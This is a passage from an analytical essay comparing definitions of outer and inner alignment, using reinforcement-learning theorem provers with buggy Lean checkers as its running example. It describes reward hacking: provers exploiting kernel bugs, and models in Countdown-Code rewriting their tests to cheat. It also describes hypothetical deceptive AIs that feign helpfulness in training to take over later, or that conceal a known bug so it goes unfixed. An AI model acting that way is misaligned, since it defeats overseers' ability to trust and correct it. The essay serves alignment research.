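This sort of side effect can be large. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with prompts that included an answer suggested by another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion on the test questions, although following a wrong suggestion had never earned them any reward. The feedback was correct throughout, so by Shah's test this is an inner failure.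 Training might likewise make a prover more likely to trigger a bug it has never triggered, for example because its valid proofs use the same obscure features of Lean. The causal argument would still hold, because the score that the bug *would* have earned had no effect on training.

The effect of training on a very rare exploit is harder to predict. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models play a game in which a key usually works and they must decide when to switch to a hammer. Reinforcement learning generally moved them toward the better choice, but when the switch was rare, training strengthened the old habit and did worse than no training. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which even an initially rare pattern of reasoning comes to dominate if training is diverse enough. A kernel bug that proves False would earn the reward on every theorem, while most proof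 techniques work only on some, so I expect diverse training to favor exploiting the bug once the model has found it.

The causal argument explains a model only after it has been trained. Before the run, a laboratory choosing a checker has no log to consult and can't know which outputs will come up. A clean log from this year's prover is also weak evidence about next year's prover, which will write different proofs. The causal argument doesn't answer Hubinger's reason for judging the reward function itself, which is that the function outlasts the models trained on it.

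### The objective alone, or the whole training process

John Wentworth's *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) started an argument over what kind of thing can be outer aligned. Wentworth's example was evolution, which in effect trained humans to reproduce in their ancestors' environment. Wanting birth control pills did no harm to reproduction there, because the pills didn't exist, but it does now. Wentworth called this an outer alignment failure because fitness in the ancestral environment is a poor proxy for fitness in the modern one. On this view, outer alignment is a property of an objective together with its training environment, and the pair is outer aligned only if every system that performs well in training would also perform well in deployment.

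Wentworth argued that perfect optimization would then rule out inner failures. If a policy that behaves badly was optimal in training, the objective and environment allowed bad behavior, which is an outer failure. Otherwise, the optimization was imperfect. Even a model that behaves well only until training ends would be an outer failure if it scored as high as possible in training.

Ngo objected that no training environment matches the real world exactly, so almost every failure in deployment would count as an outer alignment failure. Wentworth replied that a training procedure can be robust to changes it hasn't encountered. Hubinger agreed with Ngo on the definition, saying that outer alignment concerns the objective function, not the training process. If the data includes deployment, a deceptive model must misbehave on some data point and lose reward there, so Hubinger classed all deception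 as an inner failure.

Wentworth found a problem with this appeal to unlimited data. An average depends on how often each input occurs, and 25% or 98% of the inputs in an unlimited dataset could come from training. Suppose two patients have the same MRI scan and only one has cancer. The best prediction depends on how often that scan goes with cancer, which may differ between training and deployment. Provers mostly avoid this problem. Lean should give the same verdict on the same statement and text every time, and a policy can answer each statement separately, so doubling a theorem's frequency changes J without changing which policies maximize it. Frequency still affects what a real network learns, because the network has to use one set of weights for all the theorems.

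Shah preferred to call a reward outer aligned if it "incentivizes good behavior on the training distribution", and to put behavior in deployment under robustness or inner alignment. Shah defined inner alignment by good behavior rather than by the reward, and used an example to show why. Suppose an agent trains in a grid world without lava, under a reward function that happens to assign +100 to lava. In deployment, the agent walks through lava whenever it can. If outer alignment covers only training, and inner alignment means doing well according to the reward function, then the reward counts as outer aligned and the agent as inner aligned, despite the bad behavior.

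A prover that finds its first kernel bug after deployment is in the same position, because its invalid proofs would all score 1. Anyone who judges the reward only by its training data therefore needs another standard for the trained model, such as whether its proofs are valid.

Including the training process can make a definition stricter or more lenient. Wentworth's version is stricter than Hubinger's because even a sound checker with faithful statements fails it, since a table of memorized proofs would perform perfectly in training but be useless afterwards. Shah's version is more lenient, at least if only sampled outputs count. By the end of the exchange, Wentworth accepted that it was reasonable to separate the objective from generalization errors, but still found the names misleading.

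A comment on *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* proposes a compromise, which is to judge a reward by whether outcomes would be good enough if the actual AI maximized it as well as it could. The reward doesn't have to withstand arbitrary optimization, because the AI's abilities are limited. If the pipeline has a bug that is hard to trigger, the reward passes for a prover that couldn't trigger it and fails for one that could, whether or not the exploit ever appeared in training. I think this definition fits an engineer's concerns better than the others, although using it requires estimating what a model could find if it tried.

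### One checker, two verdicts

In ordinary supervised learning, the data exist before training starts, so if someone has labeled a cat as a dog, anyone can look for the error from the beginning. A laboratory that trains a prover chooses the statements in advance, but the model writes the proofs during training. The bug therefore enters the data only when the model first writes text that triggers it.

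Suppose the first exploit in a 1,000-step run appears at step 600. An auditor who reads the log after step 599 would pass the reward, because every rewarded proof so far is valid. One step later, the same auditor would fail it, even though nobody has changed the checker or the statements.

For models that never stop training, Shah suggests picking a moment, treating everything before it as training data and everything after it as test data, and then asking whether a failure came from bad feedback or bad generalization. For a catastrophe, Shah would pick the moment when the model begins to carry out its plan. Strangely, this method can classify two identical exploits by the prover as different kinds of failure. The data before the first exploit are clean, so that exploit counts as bad generalization, an inner failure. By the time of the second, the model has already earned a reward for the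 first, so the feedback is bad and the failure is outer.

The verdict also depends on luck. With 256 problems per step and 32 attempts at each, as in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training, 1,000 steps produce about 8.2 million proof attempts. Suppose each attempt has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of triggering the bug. The expected number of exploits is then 0.82, and the chance of none is e^−0.82, or about 44%. Two laboratories that follow the same training procedure would have a roughly even chance of reaching opposite verdicts.

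One of Hilton's readers objected that outer alignment is no more a data quality problem than a cosmic ray problem, since a model would also turn out aligned if the right cosmic rays hit the processor. The reader argued that a real solution has to use data people can obtain. The objection has some force here, because a laboratory can't simply choose to have a log without exploits. The dependable way to get one is to improve the checker.

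If engineers fix the kernel bug at step 700 and the whole log counts, the run remains an outer failure to the end. If only recent feedback counts, the reward passes again immediately, though the model still has whatever habit it picked up in the previous hundred steps. Ngo's discussion of continuing training is some help here. If new rewards would quickly remove the habit, it survives because of the choice of rewards. Otherwise, the cause lies earlier, in the old rewards or in the inductive biases. Ngo treats this distinction as a spectrum and sees no need to decide whether "quickly" means 10 training steps or 100,000.

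A defender of these definitions can accept that the verdict reverses, because the definitions are about the feedback, and the feedback changed at step 600. But then "outer aligned" describes a training run up to a certain point, and applying the term to a checker is misleading.

### How many bad rewards are enough

Shah acknowledged that the feedback definition does not specify how many bad rewards make a failure outer. Another commenter on the list looks for any moment in training when the model acted against the programmer's intention and was rewarded anyway. By that test, one rewarded exploit among 8.2 million proofs could be enough to make the failure outer.

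However, counting bad rewards in the log is a poor guide to the damage, because an exploit gets the same log entry however much it changes the model. Under GRPO, an exploit changes the model a lot if it is the only success among 32 attempts at a theorem, but has no effect if the other 31 attempts are valid proofs.

Ngo's measure handles this better because it is based on the effect. A failure is most clearly outer when a few data points that are easy to correct contributed heavily to the misbehavior. How easy they are to correct depends on the available tools, since a bogus proof that fooled one kernel may be hard to identify until someone runs a second. Ngo accepts that the boundary will move as people get better at assigning rewards, and considers this an advantage because outer failures are easier to see and repair. Ngo puts tampering with the physical implementation of the reward in a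 separate category, which could matter for a proof text that alters the checker instead of exploiting an error in the kernel.

Hilton's inequality doesn't count errors at all. It asks which policy comes out ahead, and here the all-or-nothing reward causes trouble. Swapping one of the best honest policy's proofs for the exploit leaves J unchanged, as it did under Hubinger's definition, so honest and cheating policies tie and the inequality fails. (If the training set includes statements with no proof, a cheating policy can even score higher.)

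J scores each policy on the outputs that policy would produce, regardless of what the model wrote in the actual training run. So although the definition refers to the training distribution, whether a buggy checker satisfies it doesn't depend on whether the model ever finds the bug.

There are ways to avoid the tie, none of them very satisfactory:

- Replace "higher" with "at least as high". A reward that gives 1 to every text would then pass.
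- Give credit only for outputs that the log records as successes. If the log contains no exploit, no policy can gain by cheating. But a valid proof that the model happened not to write also earns nothing, and on theorems with no recorded success, honest and cheating policies still tie at zero.
- Pay exploits slightly less. If an exploit earns 1 − c, a policy that cheats on a fraction ε of otherwise provable theorems falls behind by εc. The inequality holds for any positive c, but with c = 0.01 and ε = 0.001 the gap is one in 100,000, too small to have much influence on training. And a pipeline that could recognize exploits well enough to underpay them could simply reject them.

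A length penalty doesn't require the pipeline to detect exploits, but it would favor honest proofs only if they were shorter than the exploit. A short text that proves False would score higher than an honest proof of any hard theorem.

### The four cases

The table uses the validity standard for the first three cases. The column for the inequality covers only behavior on the training statements. The last column assumes the finished prover later misbehaves in the way the case suggests.

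| Case | Hilton: an honest policy scores strictly higher | Shah: the feedback given was good | Ngo: main cause of a later failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sound checker, faithful statements | Pass | Pass | Inductive biases |
| 2. Bug never met in training | Fail | Pass, if only sampled proofs count | Inductive biases |
| 3. Bug met and rewarded in training | Fail | Fail | Training rewards, if correcting them would have prevented it |
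| 4. Vacuous statement in the training set | Depends on what the designers wanted | Depends on what the designers wanted | Training data, if removing the statement would have prevented it |

Case 1 satisfies the inequality because a sound checker never rewards an invalid proof, so there are no cheating policies to compare with the honest ones. A prover trained in this run might still act foolishly on a new theorem, but its training rewards would not be the cause.

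Shah's verdict on case 2 is conditional because Shah conceded that this approach still requires some hypothetical rewards. Judging the feedback in a training situation may require knowing what reward a different answer would have received. For every theorem in the training set, the text that triggers the bug is one such answer. If these unused answers count, case 2 fails just as case 3 does, and the causal argument no longer supports the definition. If they don't count, the reward passes and a bogus proof in deployment is blamed on generalization, which seems odd when the kernel itself is faulty.

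The definitions based on feedback do best on Case 3. The model earned points for bogus proofs, the log records which ones, and an engineer can repair the kernel, remove the bad rewards and train again. Ngo's approach, unlike the others, also tests whether the bad rewards were the main cause of the cheating. They weren't if the retrained prover still cheats when it encounters another bug.

In case 4, the faulty statement is in the dataset before training begins, so an audit could find it without running the model. It resembles the mundane data problems that Hilton worried about, where people carry out a sound method badly. Removing the statement is easy, but it is less clear what misbehavior that would prevent. The reward may have taught the prover to look for impossible hypotheses, which is good mathematical practice, or to use them without telling anyone, which is less helpful to a user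 who has made a typo. The log shows a valid proof and a reward of 1 either way, and whether that was bad feedback depends on what the designers were trying to reward.

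## Judging a reward by what its designer intended

Hubinger's definition and the definitions based on feedback both left case 4 partly open, because neither settles what the designers of a prover want. Another approach begins with that question. It counts a reward as outer aligned if the reward, as the designer specified it, captures the goal the designer had in mind. (The intent here is the designer's. Hubinger's "intent aligned" is about what a model is trying to do.)

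### The designer's objective

In *Outer Alignment*, on the alignment research website Alignment Forum, markovial, Pace and Dakara define the problem as specifying a reward function that captures human preferences. They ask whether the loss function matches "the intended goal of its designers" and whether it leaves "no exploitable loopholes". These questions can have different answers for a theorem prover. If a designer wants valid proofs and specifies valid proofs, the reward matches the intended goal, but a bug in the proof-checking kernel is still a loophole. The intent-based definition uses only the first question.

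The phrase "intended goal" comes from a paper by Hubinger and colleagues. An early reader wanted a shorter name for it. A co-author had none to offer, but replied that "human values" might do, though people usually want something much smaller, such as to "move one strawberry onto a plate without killing everyone". Another reader preferred "designer's objective". The strawberry request combines a task with a limit on what the machine may do along the way, and someone who asks for proofs may also intend both.

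### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

A distinction by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini makes this view more precise. They wrote the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog, which sorted safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance, as Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Under specification, they separated three descriptions of a system's purpose:

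- The ideal specification is a perfect description of what the designer wants. It is hypothetical, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes. For a prover, it might be correct proofs of the theorems people care about, with no harm to anyone.
- The design specification is the objective the designer actually states, such as a reward of 1 for a valid proof of the listed formal statement.
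- The revealed specification is the objective an observer would recover from the system's behavior, much like the behavioral objective in Hubinger's definition.

The designer asked for the wrong thing if the design specification differs from the ideal specification, and didn't get what they asked for if the revealed specification differs from the design specification.

A kernel bug doesn't fit neatly into either gap, since it exists before the model has done anything. A later refinement of the scheme makes room for it by adding an implementation specification, which is something a machine can execute, between the design and the behavior. In the notation used for the checking pipeline,

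R_spec(s, p) = 1 if valid(s, p), and 0 otherwise;
R_code(s, p) = 1 if accepts(s, p), and 0 otherwise.

Under the intent-based definition, outer alignment depends on whether R_spec captures the designer's goal. Whether R_code agrees with R_spec on every pair of statement and text is a separate engineering question. They disagree when a text exploits a kernel bug (R_spec = 0, R_code = 1) or when a valid proof takes too long to check (R_spec = 1, R_code = 0).

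Researchers have disagreed about where outer alignment belongs in this scheme. Commenting on the refinement, Hubinger matched it to the gap between the ideal and the design, which is the reading the intent-based definition needs. One of the refinement's authors was not sure, and would count tampering with the reward as an outer alignment problem caused by flaws in the implementation. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) also treats tampering as an outer alignment problem. It studies agents that interfere with the program computing their reward, and describes its focus as "solely on outer alignment".

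### A wrong goal and a wrong program

The case for Hubinger's reading is that the two kinds of error need different repairs. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof of False, its developers fix the kernel and still want valid proofs. If a reversed inequality makes the four-squares theorem vacuous, someone has to rewrite the statement. So if the designer meant "provable in this logic", the kernel bug is a software error that leaves the specification intact, while the vacuous statement is an error in what someone specified.

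According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, Alan Turing drew a similar distinction between errors of functioning, in which a machine fails to carry out its program, and errors of conclusion, in which the machine works correctly but doesn't do the job people wanted. An error of conclusion can occur when a program meets a specification that misstates what its users require, as with the vacuous statement. A later taxonomy has a separate class, material errors, for programs that violate their specifications, and a kernel bug belongs in that class.

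The verdict under this definition also stays the same throughout training because R_spec does not change, whereas under the feedback definitions it could change partway through. A laboratory can therefore ask whether valid proofs are the right thing to reward before it spends months hardening a checker, and finding another bug in the checker will not change the answer.

### Three things a designer may have meant

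The verdict is only as definite as the goal, and people who train provers want at least three different things.

Some designers want only valid proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of AlphaProof, DeepMind's prover. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones, which AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove. The researchers considered each formal statement useful "regardless of its fidelity" to the original, because AlphaProof could practice even on a mistranslated problem. For designers with this goal, the vacuous four-squares theorem is an easy exercise, and rewarding its one-line proof is not a mistake.

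Others want an answer to the informal question of whether a theorem means what people claim. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, distinguishes this from the formal question of whether a text is a derivation in a formal system. A machine can answer the formal question, but Pollack argues that it cannot answer the informal one, because that requires comparing a formal theorem with an informal claim. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) applies the informal question to its training data, requiring each formal statement to capture the original problem accurately, including its assumptions and implicit definitions.

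A valid proof can fail to answer the question even when the statement isn't vacuous. Suppose a problem asks for all real numbers x with x² = 4, and the model must fill in the answer as well as prove it correct. It could write "the set of all real x with x² = 4". The proof is trivial and Lean accepts it, but the reader wanted to know that x is 2 or −2. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes this trick and blocks it by allowing new answers only if all the candidates the prover was given are integers or decimals. New answers must also be of the same type as the candidates, so the model can't restate the condition as its answer.

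A reward's designers can have different goals at different times. Experts translated the non-geometry problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by hand for AlphaProof. A proof of a mistranslated problem would have been worthless in the competition, whereas in training a mistranslation had only produced another exercise. It is therefore best to define the designer's objective for a particular use of the reward.

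A third possible goal is that the model do nothing else harmful. Lean executes the text it checks, so a text could contain a valid proof and also delete the user's files. R_spec and R_code both give such a text a 1. This reward matches what designers intended if they wanted only valid proofs, or if they wanted an answer to the informal question and the formal statement was faithful to it. For designers who also wanted the model not to delete files, the specification is incomplete.

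### Who is responsible for the rest

It seems harsh to fault a theorem-proving reward for not mentioning files. Chris Leong traces this sort of discomfort to the history of the terms. In Leong's account, people first used them to discuss artificial general intelligence, where outer alignment meant writing down a reward for all of human values. A system with a purpose that broad has to avoid every kind of harm, so a reward that leaves one out is incomplete.

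Intuitions conflict about whether to blame a narrow system's failure on its reward. Leong's example is an AI that earns a reward for correct answers and kidnaps people to make them ask it easy questions. The reward looks faulty because a penalty for kidnapping would have discouraged this. But the reward scored answers correctly, which was all it was supposed to do, so the failure also looks like one of generalization. Leong's solution is to decide how to divide responsibilities between the reward function and the training process, which then lets people say which of the two failed.

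The designer of a prover can divide responsibilities among more parts of the process. The reward could check validity, while the people who prepare the dataset make sure its statements are faithful. A sandbox could isolate hostile code, and a filter could remove comments before anyone reads them. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover that partly divides responsibilities this way. When a problem in its dataset comes with an informal proof, a judge predicts whether the formal proof is faithful to it, and the training process excludes proofs that don't match. Lean checks validity and the judge checks part of faithfulness, so a designer who wants answers to informal questions needn't rely on Lean's verdict alone.

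However, a duty has to be assigned to something that can perform it. Suppose a laboratory makes "training" responsible for harmlessness but trains only on the checker's verdicts. A harmless proof and a proof that also deletes files both earn 1, so in practice the laboratory has assigned the duty to nothing. The duties also have to be divided before any accident, because otherwise people can always reassign the unmet duty from the reward to something else.

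### Is the definition too easy to satisfy?

Critics can raise the same complaint about the distinction between the specification and the code. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Its designers could say that their real specification was "stack the blocks" and that the height formula was a buggy implementation of it. If designers can always say this, no reward is ever outer misaligned, and the term is useless.

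The critics also argue that R_spec never affects the model, because every update depends on what the running code returned. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects models, so it would seem to be R_code, although Hubinger and colleagues also write of "the specified loss function". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) adds that no implementation of an abstract objective can be perfectly faithful, because some sequences of actions physically replace the objective. Training on R_spec itself may therefore be impossible, even if R_spec is flawless.

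Krakovna and colleagues also treat exploitable bugs as a form of misspecification. A simulated robot learning to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting an error in the simulator. They argue that the underlying problem was a false assumption about the simulator's physics, not "the bug itself", and that this assumption made the task misspecified. They say the same of a traffic system whose designers assume that the routing software has no security holes. By this reasoning, someone who rewards whatever Lean accepts has assumed that the kernel is sound, and a kernel bug makes the specification wrong.

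An older distinction also counts against the intent-based view. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a misspecified reward function, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Overwriting the checker is tampering, but a text that triggers a soundness bug leaves the checker unchanged. That fits gaming better, and gaming exploits a fault in the reward function.

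The best reply to the charge that designers can easily excuse failures is that a specification is more than whatever the designer later claims to have meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Raymond Turner's criterion that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over an artifact, so if the two disagree, people correct the artifact. *Computational Intention* calls this the direction of governance. Its practical test is to look for a description that existed before the failure and ask whether people would change the description or the artifact.

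Lean passes this test easily because its logic is specified on paper, and when a kernel deviates from that logic, programmers repair the kernel. The Lego reward fails because its code computed the height of the bottom face just as its designers had specified, and there was no earlier, more exact description for the code to violate. The designers had to change the specification itself, so this was a real outer alignment failure, regardless of what they say they intended.

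Under this test, the fault can also lie with the prover's designer. For example, the training script that rewards the single word `sorry` does so because the file compiles. If the laboratory's written specification was "a valid proof from the three usual axioms", the script is a faulty implementation. If it was "a file that compiles without errors", the script is correct and the specification is bad. The code and rewards are identical in both cases, which will bother anyone who thinks outer alignment should depend on what the model experiences. But each laboratory can use the result to identify what to fix.

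Engineers also sometimes revise a specification, according to the encyclopedia, when the system would cost too much to build. If a laboratory knows that its time limit rejects some valid proofs and decides to keep the limit, it has in effect changed its specification to "a valid proof that Lean can check in time". If it accepted a known soundness bug in the same way, the specification would become "a text this kernel accepts", and the laboratory could no longer call the bug a software error.

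The point about the running code is harder to answer, and a defender of the intent-based definition should concede most of it. R_spec can't explain what a model learned if R_code returned something else. The definition therefore needs a second requirement, that the code follow the specification, and a laboratory has to meet both. The drawback is that this view has three gaps where Hubinger and colleagues had two: between the goal and the specification, between the specification and the code, and between the code and what the model pursues. If a prover learns to exploit a kernel bug, its specification may be good and it may pursue exactly what the code rewards. Its failure is then neither outer nor inner, so anyone who sorts all alignment problems into those two categories will miss it.

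### The four cases

The table gives the verdict on R_spec for each goal, with the second requirement in the last column.

| Case | Goal: valid proofs | Goal: answers to the informal problems | Goal: valid proofs and no other harm | Does the code follow the specification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sound checker, faithful statements | Pass | Pass | Fail, unless something else has that duty | Yes |
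| 2. Bug never met in training | Pass | Pass | Fail, unless something else has that duty | No |
| 3. Bug met and rewarded in training | Pass | Pass | Fail, unless something else has that duty | No |
| 4. Vacuous statement in the training set | Pass | Fail | Fail, unless something else has that duty | Yes |

Cases 2 and 3 get the same verdict, as they did under Hubinger's definition, but with valid proofs as the goal, the verdict is now a pass. In case 3 the pass is hard to accept without the last column, because the model has collected points for bogus proofs, and a laboratory told only that the reward is "outer aligned" would have no reason to look at the kernel. In case 2 the pass seems more natural, though the laboratory still has a bug to fix before it trains a stronger prover.

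Whether the typo in case 4 is an outer alignment failure depends on what counts as the specification. The test of which side people would change seems to make the typo an implementation error as well. The theorem about four squares was in textbooks before anyone typed it into Lean, and people who found a mismatch would correct the Lean version, not the textbook. The encyclopedia's account allows for this, since it arranges a system in levels, from intention through specification and program to execution, and each level can serve as the specification for the one below it. A defender who wants the typo to count as an outer alignment failure has to say which level is the specification.

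Pollack's two questions suggest where to draw the line between specification and implementation. People can settle whether a kernel follows Lean's logic by proof or by comparing independent kernels, because the kernel and the logic are both formal objects. Deciding whether a Lean statement matches a sentence in a textbook takes human judgment. If the specification is the last description exact enough for a machine to check the code against, it includes the formal statements as well as the logic. The kernel bug is then an error in the implementation, while the typo is in the specification itself, so someone who wanted the real four-squares theorem can say that the reward was for proving the wrong statement.

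## The view that rewards should not be sorted this way

The definitions based on optimal policies, training data and intent give different ways to judge a reward. Two critics doubt that the judgment is worth making under any of them. Rohin Shah argues that "outer" and "inner" are poor labels for failures, and Alex Turner argues that a reward doesn't need to express what its designers want.

### A quiz with two scenarios

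Shah gave a quiz to ten or more full-time alignment researchers. In the first scenario, an AI learns to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers check whether each one is useful, and the AI earns a reward if they merge it. The programmers never judge wrongly during training. After deployment, the AI builds farms where people must spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

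The second scenario is the same, except that the AI noticed it was in training. It was already planning to take over the world, and it wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful.

Most of the researchers called the first scenario an outer failure, and almost all of them called the second an inner failure. But the second scenario is the first with more information, so if the second is clearly an inner failure, the first has to be either an inner failure or ambiguous.

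The same trick works with a prover. Suppose every proof that Lean accepts during training is valid, but after release the prover starts submitting bogus proofs that exploit a kernel bug. The checker seems to be at fault. If we add that the prover had found the bug during training and avoided it so that nobody would fix it, the model seems to be at fault instead, even though the checker, the training log and the bogus proofs are the same in both versions.

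One commenter defended the majority's answers, saying the first scenario had seemed ambiguous but much more likely to be outer. This is coherent, since people can guess and then revise when they learn more. Shah doubted that it explained the results, because anyone who hears the first scenario should find the second fairly likely. Shah guessed, among other things, that people say "outer" when a story describes the training process and "inner" when it describes the model's thinking, but most serious failures involve both.

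The quiz is better evidence against snap judgments than against definitions. Shah noted that people changed their minds quickly once they discussed it, and that any of the proposed definitions would classify the two scenarios consistently. One objection to the definitions themselves is that a definition based on the designer's objective requires knowing what reward the programmers would have given in situations that never arose. Provers mostly avoid this difficulty because anyone can run Lean on a text to check whether it is accepted, though people can still disagree about whether the objective was a valid proof or one that Lean accepts. The definition based on feedback also depends on what counts as good feedback, and looking for the main cause of a failure often turns up several.

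Shah concluded that people shouldn't try to place every failure on one side or the other. What remains useful, in Shah's view, is a way to structure a plan:

1. Decide what good feedback is.
2. Build a process that gives it.
3. Look for new situations in which the AI would act badly, and fix those.

The second step is roughly outer alignment and the third is roughly inner alignment, but the boundary between them depends on the first step. If good feedback must reward only proofs that the model wrote for good reasons, then inspecting the model for deception belongs to the second step, although most people would call it inner alignment. Shah would rather drop both terms and talk about the quality of the feedback, the range of the data, and what the model knows that its overseers don't.

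### Rewards as chisels

Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, criticizes the strategy of training a system on an objective and getting it to care about nothing else. The objective would have to capture what people want so well that a very capable system could safely maximize it. Turner calls finding such an objective "robust grading" and thinks it may be harder than the entire alignment problem.

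A system that cares only about its grade has a reason to search for mistakes in the grader. Turner is 95% confident that such mistakes will exist, because there are so many possible inputs, the system searching them would be superintelligent, and most real tasks have no clear-cut test of success. So people who want diamonds should build a system that cares about diamonds, not one that cares about a grader's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce.

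Turner thinks this is possible because, in training, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to the output. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it treats for lifting its front paws. The trainer has no interest in lifted paws themselves, but rewarding them leads to standing. Turner compares a reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves.

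Part of the evidence comes from people. A woman with chronic pain had an electrode in her thalamus that she could activate herself. The stimulation was erotic, and over two years she often spent whole days on it, neglecting her family and her hygiene. Human reward circuitry is evidently easy to exploit, yet people who grow up with it come to care about their friends and families. Turner estimates that the human case is about one bit of evidence against thinking in terms of outer and inner alignment, enough to double the odds against it. This is modest evidence, and AI systems may not learn as people do.

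Turner makes an exception for chess, where a program can tell exactly who has won, and would simply reward winning. This exception makes provers an awkward example for the critique, because Lean's logic is as precise as the rules of chess. Robust grading therefore looks much closer to achievable for proofs than for diamonds. However, the software that implements the logic is less reliable, and there is no exact test for whether a formal statement matches what its author meant.

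### Can a faulty checker train an honest prover?

Applied to provers, Turner's view implies that a checker with bugs can still train a model to prove theorems honestly, as long as the model doesn't find the bugs early. At first the model can write only short, ordinary proofs, so those earn all the rewards. The updates strengthen the habits behind them, such as looking for a useful lemma or splitting a problem into cases. By the time the model is capable of finding a kernel bug, it may have no inclination to look for one, and it can't be rewarded for an exploit it never tries. Turner gives the similar example of someone who likes candy and swears off dentists, and so never learns what rewards a dentist's office might offer.

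The arithmetic of GRPO partly supports this. An exploit that is the only success among 32 attempts gets a weight of 5.6. If 28 honest proofs of the same theorem succeed alongside it, its weight is √(3/29), or about 0.32, 17 times smaller. An exploit therefore does less damage if it appears after the model has become good at the training theorems. But laboratories tend to train on theorems that the model can barely prove, and on those even a late exploit can get a weight of 5.6.

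*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the claim. Its models had to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target, but they could also cheat by changing the numbers or the target, or by rewriting the test that determined their reward. Of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though cheating would have earned the same reward.

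The results were different when Khalifa and colleagues first trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, were cheats. In two of the previously honest models, cheating then peaked at 80–90% during reinforcement learning, and one of them cheated 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Another, Llama 3.1 8B, still hardly cheated.

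So a faulty reward doesn't always produce a model that cheats, and a small amount of early experience can matter a lot, as Turner would expect. The experiment is less reassuring about stronger provers, because the models were small and o4-mini, which was only supplying examples, sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. A prover may likewise have learned to cheat in earlier training, before it wrote any Lean.

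Engineers can also change what a model learns from a faulty reward without fixing the reward. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts explicitly justify the unwanted behavior. The aim is to keep the flawed rewards from affecting what the model does after training, when the prompts no longer justify that behavior. For example, a prover's training prompt might explicitly allow any text that Lean accepts, even text that exploits a bug. The checker would still have the bug, but the model might learn to exploit bugs only when a prompt allows it.

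### Two conditions that are enough together

Turner's argument shows at most that a safe prover doesn't need a flawless reward. The best defense of the outer–inner split accepts this. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano said that one generally can't look at a system and label one part outer alignment and another inner alignment. He mostly uses the terms for a two-step plan, which is to find an objective that captures what people want well enough and then build a system that pursues that objective and does no other optimization.

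If both steps succeed, the system is safe, but it can also be safe if they don't. For example, a prover trained with a faulty checker may still be honest, but this plan no longer provides a reason to expect it.

A comment on *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* (2023) defends the split in a similar way. The post proposes listing the root causes of a failure instead of putting it in a category. In one example, hide-and-seek players exploit a glitch to remove a ramp that the seekers need, and the post attributes this to both the reward and the game's physics. The commenter replied that such a list helps to explain failures but doesn't divide the safety problem into parts whose solutions would together solve the whole. The commenter also wondered whether outer and inner alignment are any easier than the whole problem, which is also Turner's complaint.

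The first condition can be weaker than Turner's robust grading. Commenting on a draft of Turner's essay, Christiano said it could be enough for the reward to correlate with people's judgment in the situations the system can reach, so that the system can't predict where the two differ. By that standard, a kernel bug is tolerable as long as the prover can't predict which bad proofs Lean will accept.

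Christiano also finds the first condition useful by itself when no single decision can do much harm. With a good reward, people can keep retraining the system and correct its mistakes as they appear. Most theorem proving is like this, because a bogus proof of an exercise does little harm. However, someone still has to notice that the proof is bogus, which a faulty checker will not help them do.

Hubinger has accepted part of the criticism. In a passage Turner quotes, Hubinger says the terminology's biggest mistake was to assume that researchers would first look for an aligned loss function and then try to train a model that optimizes it. Hubinger also approved a dialogue in which Turner imagines watching an agent through a window and rewarding it for reaching gold coins. The agent could fool the watcher with a fake video display. Under the definition Hubinger was then using, this possibility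 is technically no problem if training produces an agent that wants gold coins, but in practice designers should still worry about it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* still uses "inner alignment" for the problem of getting models to behave well for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in situations nobody can check.

### What was wrong with paying for false proofs

Critics who give up the term "outer misaligned" need another way to say what went wrong in case 3, where the model earned points for exploiting a bug. Turner can say that the rewards strengthened an unwanted habit, and agrees that, other things being equal, it is better to reward good behavior and penalize bad behavior. The habit may also spread to other tasks. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, models' cheating on the arithmetic task carried over to ordinary programming problems.

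But under this explanation, the fault depends on what the reward did to the model. If an inoculation prompt had prevented the damage, Turner would have little to object to, although Lean would still have accepted a false proof. The explanation is also hard to use before training, because someone would have to predict how each checker would shape the model. Turner doubts that a precise theory of this will arrive in time. One reader of the essay agreed that rewards work like chisels but concluded that people have even less control over the result.

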